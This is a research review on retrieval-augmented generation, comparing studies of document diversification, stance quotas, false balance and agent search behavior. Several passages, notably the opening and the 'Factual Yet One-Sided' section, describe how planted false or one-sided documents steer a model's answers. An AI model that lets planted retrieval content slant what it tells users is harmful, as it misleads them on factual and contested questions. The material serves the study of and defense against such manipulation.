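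An agent that finds a false page on a familiar subject may already know the right answer. When every *DeepStress* document was false, GPT-5-mini with medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, apparently from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions models can't answer from memory, accuracy fell almost to zero. The invented concept and bixonimania were extreme cases, because no model could have learned that they were false and no page contradicted them.

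The same pattern appears with real subjects. NPR reported on a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles could greatly improve models' answers once the models had been trained on them. A new falsehood is therefore likely to be most effective before anyone has fact-checked it.

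Even a popular subject can include claims that few pages address. Somebody could invent a study linking Tylenol to a rare birth defect, and an agent that searched for the study by name might find only pages that repeated the false claim. The thousands of good pages about Tylenol would help only if the agent also ran a broader search. Even then, paraphrases of a false claim can displace the original evidence, as *EchoSpec* showed with facts from Wikipedia.

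When an agent can't find an independent source, it can at least tell the user where a claim came from. NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

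## Does diversifying retrieved documents make factual answers more accurate?

Five accurate search results that repeat one another may still leave out something the answer needs. Diversifying the results should prevent this, but it can also replace a useful page with an irrelevant one. Researchers have mostly tested diversification on questions with one checkable answer, because they can count the correct answers.

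Many of these are multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one page. *Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) gives the example "Which city is the capital of the African country where Mount Kilimanjaro is located?" A system has to find that the mountain is in Tanzania and that Tanzania's capital is Dodoma. Five pages about the mountain may supply only the first fact.

### Two systems that report gains

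Rezaei and Dieng's system scores documents on their similarity to the question and on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct documents a set contains:

retrieval score = s × Vendi score + (1 − s) × similarity to the question

The weight s starts at 0.8, so the first search strongly favors variety. A language model writes an answer from the documents, and another model grades it. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the query, adjusts s and searches again. The worse the grade, the more the next search favors variety.

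The table compares this system with Adaptive-RAG, an earlier one that can also search repeatedly but doesn't control diversity. Both used GPT-3.5. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches the reference answer, while accuracy is a looser measure.

| Question set | Accuracy, Adaptive-RAG | Accuracy, Vendi-RAG | Exact match, Adaptive-RAG | Exact match, Vendi-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
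| HotpotQA | 47.0% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.8% | 61.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% |
| MuSiQue | 29.6% | 30.4% | 21.8% | 24.4% |

The accuracy gains in these results are 11.4, 4.6 and 0.8 points, but the paper's abstract lists them as 4.2, 4.1 and 1.3. A more basic problem is that the new system also grades its answers and rewrites its queries, and Rezaei and Dieng didn't report results for a version with those features but without the diversity score. The extra grading and searching might therefore explain the whole gain.

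Khan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DF-RAG*, came closer to isolating the effect of diversity. They cut long texts into passages of 100 to 300 words, used a variant of MMR to choose five, and gave these to Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. When they used the same diversity setting for every question in a set, the answers' F1 scores were 0 to 5 points higher than with ordinary ranking. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, from 0 to 100.

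These small gains are weak evidence. For each set of questions, the researchers reported the best of eleven settings, one of which was ordinary ranking, so the reported score would almost never be lower than ordinary ranking's even if diversifying didn't help.

The full DF-RAG system had larger gains because it chose a diversity setting for each question. One language model breaks the question into steps. The system then collects a set of passages at each of ten settings, and another model rates from 0 to 5 how well each set supports each step. The set with the highest total goes to the model that writes the answer. On HotpotQA with the shortest passages, this raised Llama's score from 51.1 to 58.1, compared with 53.3 for the best single setting. But on MuSiQue with 200-word passages, Qwen's score fell from 31.9 to 28.8.

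Much of the benefit may come from having a language model read ten sets of passages and pick the most useful one. That is a good way to select evidence, but it isn't the same as preferring variety.

### Studies that found little or no benefit

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 250 biomedical questions with ten passages each, changing only the retrieval method. On a scale from 0 to 1, passages scored 0.887 for containing the necessary information under ordinary ranking, and 0.775 when the system used MMR to diversify them (λ = 0.5). Answers based on MMR were also slightly less relevant to the question (0.658 compared with 0.695), but that difference could be due to chance. A language model did the scoring, and no score measured whether the final answer was correct, so the study is better evidence that MMR lost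 information than that it caused wrong answers.

Other recent tests have also been discouraging. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently worsened rankings in specialized collections. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested MMR at three strengths on questions that combine images and text, and found no measurable improvement. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) compared methods on three sets of questions, with the same number of candidate passages for each method. A determinantal point process raised exact match by only about 0.3 points over ordinary ranking, and MMR did worse than that.

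### The same questions, with and without copies

Brouillette and colleagues suspected that diversification helps when the candidate documents repeat much of the same information. To test this, they gave each HotpotQA question a fixed pool of about 100 passages, usually including the two that held the necessary facts. Each method chose five passages from that pool, and the model Qwen3.8-27B answered from those five, so any difference in the results came from the choice of passages.

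The table shows the results for 5,924 test questions when the team added no copies. Nearest-neighbor selection, the ordinary ranking method, takes the five passages closest in meaning to the question. Each question requires distinct pieces of evidence, and evidence coverage is the share of these that the selected documents contain.

| Selection method | Effective number of distinct documents | Evidence coverage | Exact match |
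|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 3.08 | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 3.16 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 3.38 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 3.73 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 4.00 | 48.1% | 36.4% |
| Determinantal point process | 3.47 | 69.1% | 45.9% |

As the passages became more varied, they contained less evidence and the model answered fewer questions correctly. Setting λ to 0.3, which MMR's inventors had suggested for overviews, lowered exact match by more than 14 points.

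Brouillette's team thinks this happens because the facts needed for one question tend to lie close together in the retriever's vector space, near the question, so a method that spreads out its choices moves away from the evidence. Better tuning couldn't have helped much, because even when the researchers used the known evidence to pick the best method for each question, coverage improved on only 5.8% of questions.

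Better relevance ranking helped far more. A cross-encoder is a slower model that reads the question and a passage together instead of comparing their vectors. Ranking the pool with one raised the share of needed passages that appeared in the top five from 74.8% to 89.6%. Applying MMR afterward lowered that share to 84.6%.

The researchers then added copies of passages with their sentences reordered, keeping the pool the same size. With the heaviest duplication, coverage under nearest-neighbor selection fell from 79.0% to 52.7%, roughly what a system would get by finding only one of the two facts every time. MMR, with λ tuned for each level of duplication, still covered 74.9%. Exact-match accuracy of the answers also fell with nearest-neighbor selection, from 50.8% to 41.7%, but stayed near 48% with MMR at λ = 0.7.

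MMR began to outperform the other method when only 0.12% to 0.30% of all passage pairs were near-duplicates. In a pool of 100 passages, which has 4,950 pairs, that is about 6 to 15 pairs.

However, the test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies were of passages that held the necessary facts, and these were the most likely to crowd out the other fact. The team also tested more natural repetition by cutting passages into overlapping windows of 60 words, as many RAG systems do. When neighboring windows shared three-quarters of their text, nearest-neighbor coverage on HotpotQA fell only to 75.0%, and tuned MMR was 1.6 points ahead. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, MMR led by almost 12 points. Even these leads may overstate MMR's advantage, because the team counted a fact as covered if any window from the right passage was selected, even one that left out the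 answer. The team also didn't test what a model would have written.

### Why MMR failed on counterarguments

MMR did worst on ArguAna, where the task is to find the counterargument to a given argument. Brouillette and colleagues found that MMR with a λ of 0.5 cut the ranking score there from 38.3 to 0.2 out of 100. On Touché, another collection of arguments, the score fell from 25.2 to 10.9. These were single runs that measured rankings rather than answers, but the losses are very large.

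Each ArguAna argument has one correct counterargument, which lies very close to it in vector space. MMR always keeps the closest text, so a score of 0.2 means that the counterargument was almost never the closest. A score of 38.3 means that it was often among the next few, so MMR dropped it as a repeat.

MMR may not find the other side of a dispute. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a retriever can score texts on the same side as dissimilar, and on ArguAna, texts that opposed each other scored as very similar.

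### A rule for when to diversify

Since neither method is best for every pool, Brouillette's team proposed a rule for choosing between them. The system first selects the nearest passages and calculates their Vendi score. It then compares the score with h, the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs:

diversify if the Vendi score of the nearest passages < h

Suppose a question needs two facts and the system has selected five passages. If every pair has a similarity of 0.95, the Vendi score is 1.25, so the five passages count as little more than one document and the system switches to MMR. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 3.41 and the system keeps the original selection. For a question that needs only one fact, the system never diversifies, because the Vendi score can't be less than 1.

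The table shows evidence coverage on HotpotQA for this rule and for always using one method. The figures come from an earlier set of runs, so a few differ slightly from those above.

| Copies added per 100 passages | Always nearest-neighbor | Always MMR (λ = 0.7) | Rule | Questions on which the rule chose MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
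| 10 | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| 25 | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 92.9% |

At every level of duplication tested, the rule performed close to the better of nearest-neighbor selection and MMR. Averaged over all eight levels, it covered 74.8% of the evidence, compared with 65.7% for nearest-neighbor selection and 73.3% for MMR. But five of the eight levels had enough copies to favor MMR. In a collection with few copies, the rule would gain much less than nine points over nearest-neighbor selection, and might gain nothing.

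The team also applied the rule, without retuning it, to 15 other tests with different questions, retrieval models or kinds of duplication. When there was little or no duplication, the rule lowered coverage by at most about a point in most tests, and by up to 2 points on TREC-COVID, where almost every candidate is relevant. With heavy duplication, it usually raised coverage, by as much as 24 points when the system selected ten HotpotQA passages instead of five.

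A search agent would first have to estimate how many facts a question needs. The researchers took this number from the benchmarks' labels and didn't test the rule with estimates. A rough estimate might be good enough, since thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5 worked about equally well on HotpotQA's two-fact questions.

The rule also doesn't check whether the passages contain the missing fact, so five unrelated passages would pass even if none of them contained it.

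### When every document contains the answer

Most of the passages that MMR could add from the HotpotQA pools were useless. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which every added document supports the right answer.

They used documents about invented events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Without any documents, the models were right only 2% to 4% of the time. For each of 1,900 questions, the team had suitable documents in five genres: news, social media, corporate writing, encyclopedia articles and blogs. Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered from one document, then from up to five. The extra documents were exact copies of the first, paraphrases of it, or documents from other genres. (In the paraphrase condition, all the documents were paraphrases.)

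The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.696 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.801 |

Documents from five genres raised correctness by 0.112 to 0.240, and the smallest model gained the most. Copies and paraphrases had little effect, except that paraphrases raised the smallest model's correctness by 0.035 and copies lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by 0.033. Repetition had a much stronger effect in Schuster's experiments, where repeating a claim could make a model abandon a government source. But those models had to choose between conflicting claims, while here every document supported the same answer.

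That also limits what the result means for search agents. Before the experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o each document separately and kept only those from which it produced the correct answer. Adding variety therefore couldn't bring in an outdated figure, a false claim or an irrelevant page. On the web it can, and the test didn't measure how often that happens.

Ross and colleagues concluded that the gain came from the variety of genres itself. To check whether the added documents had helped only by stating the answer more explicitly, they removed any document that contained the answer's exact wording or something close to it. On the 252 questions that remained, the 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 0.417 to 0.647.

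But this check doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that small models can use some documents more easily than others. On average, the four models were right 80% of the time with a single encyclopedia article and 53% with a single social media document. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia article. Gemma scored 0.824 with an encyclopedia article alone, slightly better than its 0.801 with all five genres. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of questions, but Gemma may have benefited more from one clear document than from variety. The smallest model scored 0.701 with an encyclopedia article alone and 0.772 with five genres, so the other documents probably helped it.

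### Why the studies disagree

Brouillette and colleagues argue that the systems with reported gains worked on repetitive text. DF-RAG took its passages from long documents, and Vendi-RAG searched several times and could find the same content again. They argue that the studies that found no gain used less repetitive pools. This is plausible, since they reversed the result in their experiment by adding copies and changing nothing else. But they didn't rerun the two systems on their pools, so they haven't shown that repetition explains those gains.

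Their explanation also fits the biomedical study less well. Bal and Puhan included MMR because they considered biomedical writing repetitive, since several passages from one publication can contain the same information. If their pool of passages was repetitive, MMR should have helped, but it lost information. Nobody has reported how repetitive that pool was.

Whether diversification helps also depends on how many facts a question needs. If a question needs one fact and the first page has it, four copies of that page do no harm. This may be why Brouillette's team found no significant advantage for tuned MMR on SciFact, however many copies they added. SciFact's scientific claims mostly need one document each. On MuSiQue, even without added copies, the team's own diversification method improved coverage by 1.1 points on questions that needed two passages and by 4.8 points on those that needed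 four. But diversification doesn't always help with questions that need several facts. Nearly all of Bal and Puhan's questions required more than one passage, and MMR still did worse than ordinary ranking.

Whether diversification helps probably depends mostly on whether the document it adds is more likely to contain a missing fact than the one it replaces. In a clean HotpotQA pool, about 98 of the 100 passages lacked the necessary facts, so the new passage was usually worse. In a pool full of copies, the replaced passage added nothing, so even a small chance of finding the second fact was an improvement. In Ross's experiment, every new document contained the answer.

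Suppose someone asks how many siblings the Swedish acetaminophen study compared. If an agent has found five news reports that give only the total number of children, swapping one for a less similar page might bring in the study itself, or an irrelevant page about doses for toddlers. The agent would do better to delete the obvious copies and search again for the sibling comparison. None of the fixed-pool tests allowed a second search, so their results may understate what an agent can do when it notices that a fact is missing.

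### Questions with several right answers

Variety has a clearer purpose when a question is ambiguous. "Who played the Weasley brothers in Harry Potter?" has several correct answers because there are several brothers. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (Kim et al., 2024) uses a language model to list the possible meanings of a question, retrieves passages for each, and drops passages that match few of the meanings. This is closer to xQuAD's sub-queries than to MMR, because a passage must answer part of the question, not merely be different.

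In preliminary tests on a set of ambiguous questions, one ordinary search found passages covering every answer only 34.6% of the time. Retrieving passages for each meaning of a question raised GPT-4's score for factual accuracy across those meanings from 39.6 to 41.0, and GPT-3.5's from 37.5 to 38.5. GPT-4's score rose to 42.0 with an added check that made the model answer from memory when the passages looked useless.

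The gains are modest, and guessing the meanings wasn't the only difficulty. When In and colleagues gave the retriever the correct list of meanings, it scored only 41.5 for covering the answers in five passages, compared with 37.0 when it used the model's guesses and 35.2 for an ordinary search.

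## Does balancing viewpoints help or hurt on contested questions?

When a question has several correct answers, such as who played the Weasley brothers, a good response gives them all. Pages that contradict each other are harder to handle because giving both sides equal space can create false balance, but relying on only one side of a real dispute can also mislead. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to deliberately look for opposing views.

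### The case for balance

*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a chatbot asked a question like "Should abortion be legal?" set out the main viewpoints rather than give an opinion, refuse to answer, or repeat what the user already believes. Chang and colleagues argued that refusing makes a chatbot less useful on important topics, and that agreeing with each user creates an echo chamber. They drew on Wikipedia's policy, which asks editors to represent all significant views from reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". But they trained their own system on examples with equal numbers of arguments for and against, which isn't the same as representing views in proportion.

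Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that retrieval research wrongly assumes that every question has one correct answer. Of the 36 benchmarks they surveyed, only one tested whether a system could summarize a range of opinions. For a factual question such as "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?", more evidence should make a system more certain of the answer. But small business owners disagree about tax policy, so if a user asks "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?", more evidence should give a clearer picture of that disagreement. A system that merged the owners' views into one would be inventing a consensus.

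The Amazon team used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, to measure how well search results represent opinion. Suppose 70% of a hotel's reviews are strongly negative (−30 on the team's scale) and 30% are strongly positive (+30), but 90% of the reviews a search returns are negative. Correcting this would mean moving 20% of the results by 60 points, so the distance is 0.2 × 60 = 12. When a language model labeled the opinions in each document before indexing, the distance fell by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 24% to 48% for three hotels. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared pairs of answers about the forum and preferred the new system's answer in 79% of the 48 pairs.

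In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) make a similar case for open-ended questions, where the most useful answer depends on the reader's culture, values and preferences. They found that retrieving more varied documents didn't make models' answers more varied. Their system asks the model which viewpoint its earlier answers missed, searches for evidence on it, and uses that evidence to write another answer. On 200 questions, this roughly doubled the variety of the answers compared with asking the model directly. A language model rated their quality less than 2% lower on average.

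However, this variety was spread across ten answers to each question. Someone who asks once would get one answer from one viewpoint, so the system seems better suited to brainstorming than to comparing the sides of a dispute. Hu and colleagues also warn that seeking diverse information on medical or financial questions could expose users to claims that aren't fully accurate.

### Accurate documents can still slant an answer

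Someone who controls the mix of documents a model retrieves can influence its answer without publishing anything false. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription.

The researchers started with a collection that included arguments for and against each position, then added one-sided documents that a language model wrote from real sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 new documents and, after resolving their disagreements, judged that all 252 were clearly one-sided and made only claims that their sources supported.

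Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five documents that the retriever ranked highest. Another model then classified each answer as for, against or neutral, which gave an overall stance score:

stance score = (answers for − answers against) / all classified answers

Before the team added any documents, the score was +0.043. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the arguments on each topic, the highest level tested, the score rose to +0.373 if they supported the position and fell to −0.325 if they opposed it. Even at 6.4%, the scores were +0.115 and −0.129.

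Retrieval made the problem worse by over-representing the added documents. At the highest level, they made up about 35% of what the model read when they were supportive and 28% when they were opposed, both well above their share of the collection. Checking each claim wouldn't have caught this, because the claims were accurate.

### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues then tried stance balancing. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. The system picks the two highest-ranked documents that support the position, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. If the top 20 don't include enough of one kind, it searches as far down as the 50th result. It also tells the model that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

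The table shows Claude's stance scores at the highest level of added documents:

| How the system chose five documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five results, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
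| Quota, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction did little on its own, since it couldn't supply the missing arguments. Four models from other companies showed the same pattern, although Gemma moved much less when the added documents were opposed:

| Model | Supporting added, top five | Supporting added, quota and instruction | Opposing added, top five | Opposing added, quota and instruction |
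|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

MMR removed about half of the slant, even though it ignores stance. The quota clearly beat MMR only when the added documents were opposing ones; with supporting documents, the difference could be due to chance. The quota also had an advantage because it searched 50 results, while MMR searched only 20.

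MMR let through slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did. When those documents opposed the position, MMR let through an average of 0.90 per question, compared with 0.99 for the quota, yet its answers leaned further against the position. The other documents also affect the answers, because replacing an added document with an older one that argues for the same side doesn't improve the balance.

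MMR can even rank a document on the same side above an opposing one, as it did with ArguAna's counterarguments. Agrawal and colleagues point out that opposing views often share a vocabulary, which raises their similarity scores. Suppose MMR has already picked a page arguing that standardized tests measure ability fairly. A page arguing that they don't has a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity to the first page of 0.90. A page praising the tests for being cheap has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of only 0.50. With λ at 0.5, the opposing page scores 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 and the supportive page scores 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so MMR picks the supportive page.

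A quota avoids this only if the documents are labeled correctly. On a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier labeled two documents as opposed because of their harsh language, but they were attacking online voting to defend the machines. The model ended up with four supporting documents and no opposing ones. The classifier mislabeled at least one of the five chosen documents on 30% of questions when the team had added supporting documents, and on 23% when the team had added opposing ones. Even so, the full method left no clear slant on these questions as a group.

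There is less evidence that the quota makes answers more accurate. When the team added no one-sided documents, GPT-5.4 rated the full method's answers higher for coverage of the arguments (4.51 out of 5, compared with 4.00). Its accuracy ratings were almost the same, at 4.76 with the method and 4.79 without. It judged accuracy only against the supplied documents, so an answer that repeated a document's mistake could still get full marks. A stance score near zero also doesn't guarantee that each answer is balanced, since a system would score zero if its answers supported half of the positions and opposed the other half.

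### What the quota would do to a settled question

Yang's team chose questions without a widely accepted answer. Suppose an agent applied the same quota to the claim that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, and its search returned 17 documents for the claim, two against and one neutral:

| Documents | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results | 17 (85%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
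| Five chosen by the quota | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |

The quota raises the opposing share from 10% to 40% and hides how lopsided the results were. If the documents were independent and each was right 60% of the time, a split of 17 to 2 would favor the claim by 1.5¹⁵, or about 438 to 1, while a split of 2 to 2 would favor neither side. Real pages copy one another, so 438 to 1 is much too high, but the model would receive an even split whether or not the pages were independent.

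If all of the top 20 results supported the claim, the system would search down to the 50th for two that didn't. It would therefore lose some of the benefit of a search engine that ranks false pages low.

The same quota can also help. If propagandists had published 17 of the 20 pages and the two opposing pages were accurate, the quota would raise the accurate share from 10% to 40%. It makes the evidence worse when most of the results are right, and the agent often doesn't know whether they are.

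Agrawal and colleagues anticipate the objection that seeking diverse opinions will amplify fringe views. They reply that a system should represent opinions in proportion to how common they are, not equally. In this example, the claim's supporters would get about four of the five places. That is a better result, but it depends on the truth being more common than the falsehood. Proportional representation is right for a question about what small business owners think, because the answer is the distribution of their opinions. But whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on how many people believe it, and a proportional system would still favor a false claim if enough sites had copied it.

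### What balanced coverage does to readers

Journalists have faced the same problem for decades. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, coverage of the September 2025 Tylenol announcement presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. Experiments suggest that such coverage changes what people believe experts think.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people a table showing how many experts took each side. Depending on the study, the experts were film critics judging a movie or economists judging a statement about the economy. Some participants also read one comment from each side and learned how the researcher had picked the comments.

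The extra comments made people worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. These participants also thought that experts agreed less in general, and fewer of them thought experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Koehler suggests several possible reasons, including that people give more weight to vivid individual opinions than to statistics, and that any visible conflict makes them less certain.

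Some news organizations have tried to avoid the problem by reporting the weight of evidence. According to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, the BBC and others present conflicting views but also say where most expert opinion lies. Koehler's studies found that some harm remains even when readers have the exact numbers. They didn't test whether the harm would be greater without the numbers, because every participant saw them.

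Experiments on climate change coverage suggest that false balance misleads readers and that stating the expert consensus can help. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that falsely balanced articles lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus. Explaining beforehand how such coverage misleads people prevented this, and telling them about the consensus worked even better. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that a statement of the consensus also reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. However, an earlier study found that misinformation canceled out the benefit of such a statement.

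Giving the better-supported side more speakers may not be enough. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television discussion about vaccinating against an invented disease. It found no evidence that a panel of five vaccine advocates and one denier did less damage to viewers' attitudes than a panel with three of each. Warning viewers about false balance before the discussion did reduce the damage.

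If AI answers affect people the same way, four links for a finding and one against it won't make the state of the evidence clear. The answer would have to say in words that the evidence strongly favors one side, and preferably explain why the other side is wrong. None of these experiments used AI answers, though, and Schmid's participants were highly educated.

### How models handle sources that disagree

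Giving a model documents from both sides doesn't ensure that its answer will mention the disagreement. Cattan and colleagues defined a suitable response for each type of conflict in their benchmark. If sources agree, for instance, a model should answer directly, and if opinions or research findings conflict, it should summarize the debate neutrally. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably when it could reason before answering:

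| What the sources contain | Queries | No guidance | Model names the type first | Researchers supply the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Answers that complement each other | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

When opinions or research conflicted, the model's unsuitable answers gave only one view or strongly favored one of several. The model did far better when it knew the type of conflict, so it could describe a disagreement but often didn't recognize that it should. Having the model identify the type itself also helped, producing about 43 more suitable answers in this category. But this produced about six fewer suitable answers on queries without a conflict, where models often hedged unnecessarily.

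Guidance improved how the model responded but did not improve how often it was right. On the 228 queries with a single correct answer, its responses contained that answer 90.8% of the time without guidance, 89.0% when it named the type itself, and 89.9% when the researchers supplied the type.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead measured how often an answer ignores conflicts among its sources. Their method splits the answer into individual claims and checks each against every document. One score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The other averages this ratio over all the claims:

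conflict ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Qualifying a claim can improve an answer's scores, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. For example, a page about severe allergies conflicts with "everyone should get vaccinated" but supports "most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies shouldn't." In this case, the qualification also makes the answer more accurate.

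On settled questions, however, the same scores can reward false balance because they treat every document as equally reliable. If 17 documents support the claim that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism and two oppose it, a plain statement of that claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 2/19, or 0.11. After the quota, the ratio would be 0.50. A developer who trained a model to minimize these scores might teach it to hedge about established facts.

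Asking for balance had little effect on the share of conflicted claims in models' answers. In one experiment, models read conflicting documents and wrote short reports. With no advice on handling conflicts, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports were conflicted. That fell to 50.4% when the prompt told it to be cautious and hedge, and to 50.2% when the prompt gave detailed rules about acknowledging conflicts. Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed rules (55.8%) than with no advice (53.9%).

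Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, then told them which of their claims had conflicting evidence and had them answer again. The models were 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than with a prompt that only encouraged careful use of evidence. On questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

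This is a rare case in which paying attention to conflicting evidence made answers more accurate. But the models still had to choose one answer, so the result supports reconsidering the evidence rather than presenting both sides. Reconsidering can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal.

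A skeptical user might also push a model toward false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with users who ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical. None of the models shifted toward false balance. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used language asserting the consensus almost three times as often with strongly skeptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen2.5-7B's use of such language rose less, and Mistral-7B's barely changed.

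One worrying exception was that Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened when the user was skeptical. Another was that it stated established facts about climate change less firmly over five turns of growing pressure, though it corrected myths more firmly. The models answered from memory, so Cheon's results don't show how they would respond if a search returned pages that supported the user's doubts.

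### How much balance does each kind of question need?

When a finding is settled, an agent can still read opposing pages to check for new evidence without having to include them in its answer. But a five-document quota would force it to ignore most of the supporting evidence. If the agent mentions the dispute, the experiments on journalism suggest that it should also state the consensus clearly. None of the studies of AI systems described here applied an equal quota to settled questions and counted the resulting errors, so the size of the harm is unknown.

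When experts disagree, balancing sources helps an agent find the main positions before it weighs the evidence for each. Requiring a minimum number of documents from each side would make more sense than requiring a fixed number. The agent would still see both positions, but it wouldn't have to discard a third good trial because the first two had reached the same conclusion.

The case for a quota is strongest for disputes over values, which include many of Yang's questions. A reader who sees only one side's arguments can't weigh them properly. Proportional representation isn't clearly better here, because a minority may have a good argument. But two sides may be too few. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that framing a complex topic as for or against can omit important nuance. For example, a person might support euthanasia for terminal illness but oppose it for depression.

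An agent can follow this advice only if it knows what kind of question it is answering. In Cattan's benchmark, the best model identified the type of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing "no conflict". An agent would also need to separate expert disputes from value disputes, which the benchmark groups together.

An agent has to look at the evidence behind the pages it finds, because the number of pages on each side doesn't show how well supported that side is. A split of 17 to 2 could come from a scientific consensus or a propaganda campaign, and an even split could come from a close scientific dispute or a settled finding with many vocal opponents.

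## How do an agent's own searches slant the evidence it reads?

A split of 17 pages to 2 can also come from the agent's own searches. An agent uses what it has read to decide what to search for next, which pages to open and when to stop, so the pages it reads aren't a fair sample of those available. If the first page it reads links acetaminophen to autism, it might search next for "how acetaminophen causes autism", and most of the results will present the link as established. The agent could then summarize every page accurately and still misrepresent the evidence.

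### How early findings steer a search

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first documents an agent reads can change its later queries. The researchers ran a public research agent in pairs on 36 debatable claims. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and searched the same collection, but one run's search tool favored documents that supported the claim and the other's favored documents that opposed it. By the fourth search, the two runs were using different queries in 63.9% of pairs. The researchers had made the model respond identically to identical text, so the difference came from what each run had read.

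Amani and colleagues found that, in real conversations, later queries take more of their words from earlier search results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) measures this as the share of a query's new words that appeared in earlier results. If an agent adds "siblings" and "Sweden" to its query and only "siblings" appeared earlier, the share is 50%. A match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from a page, because the agent might have thought of the word anyway.

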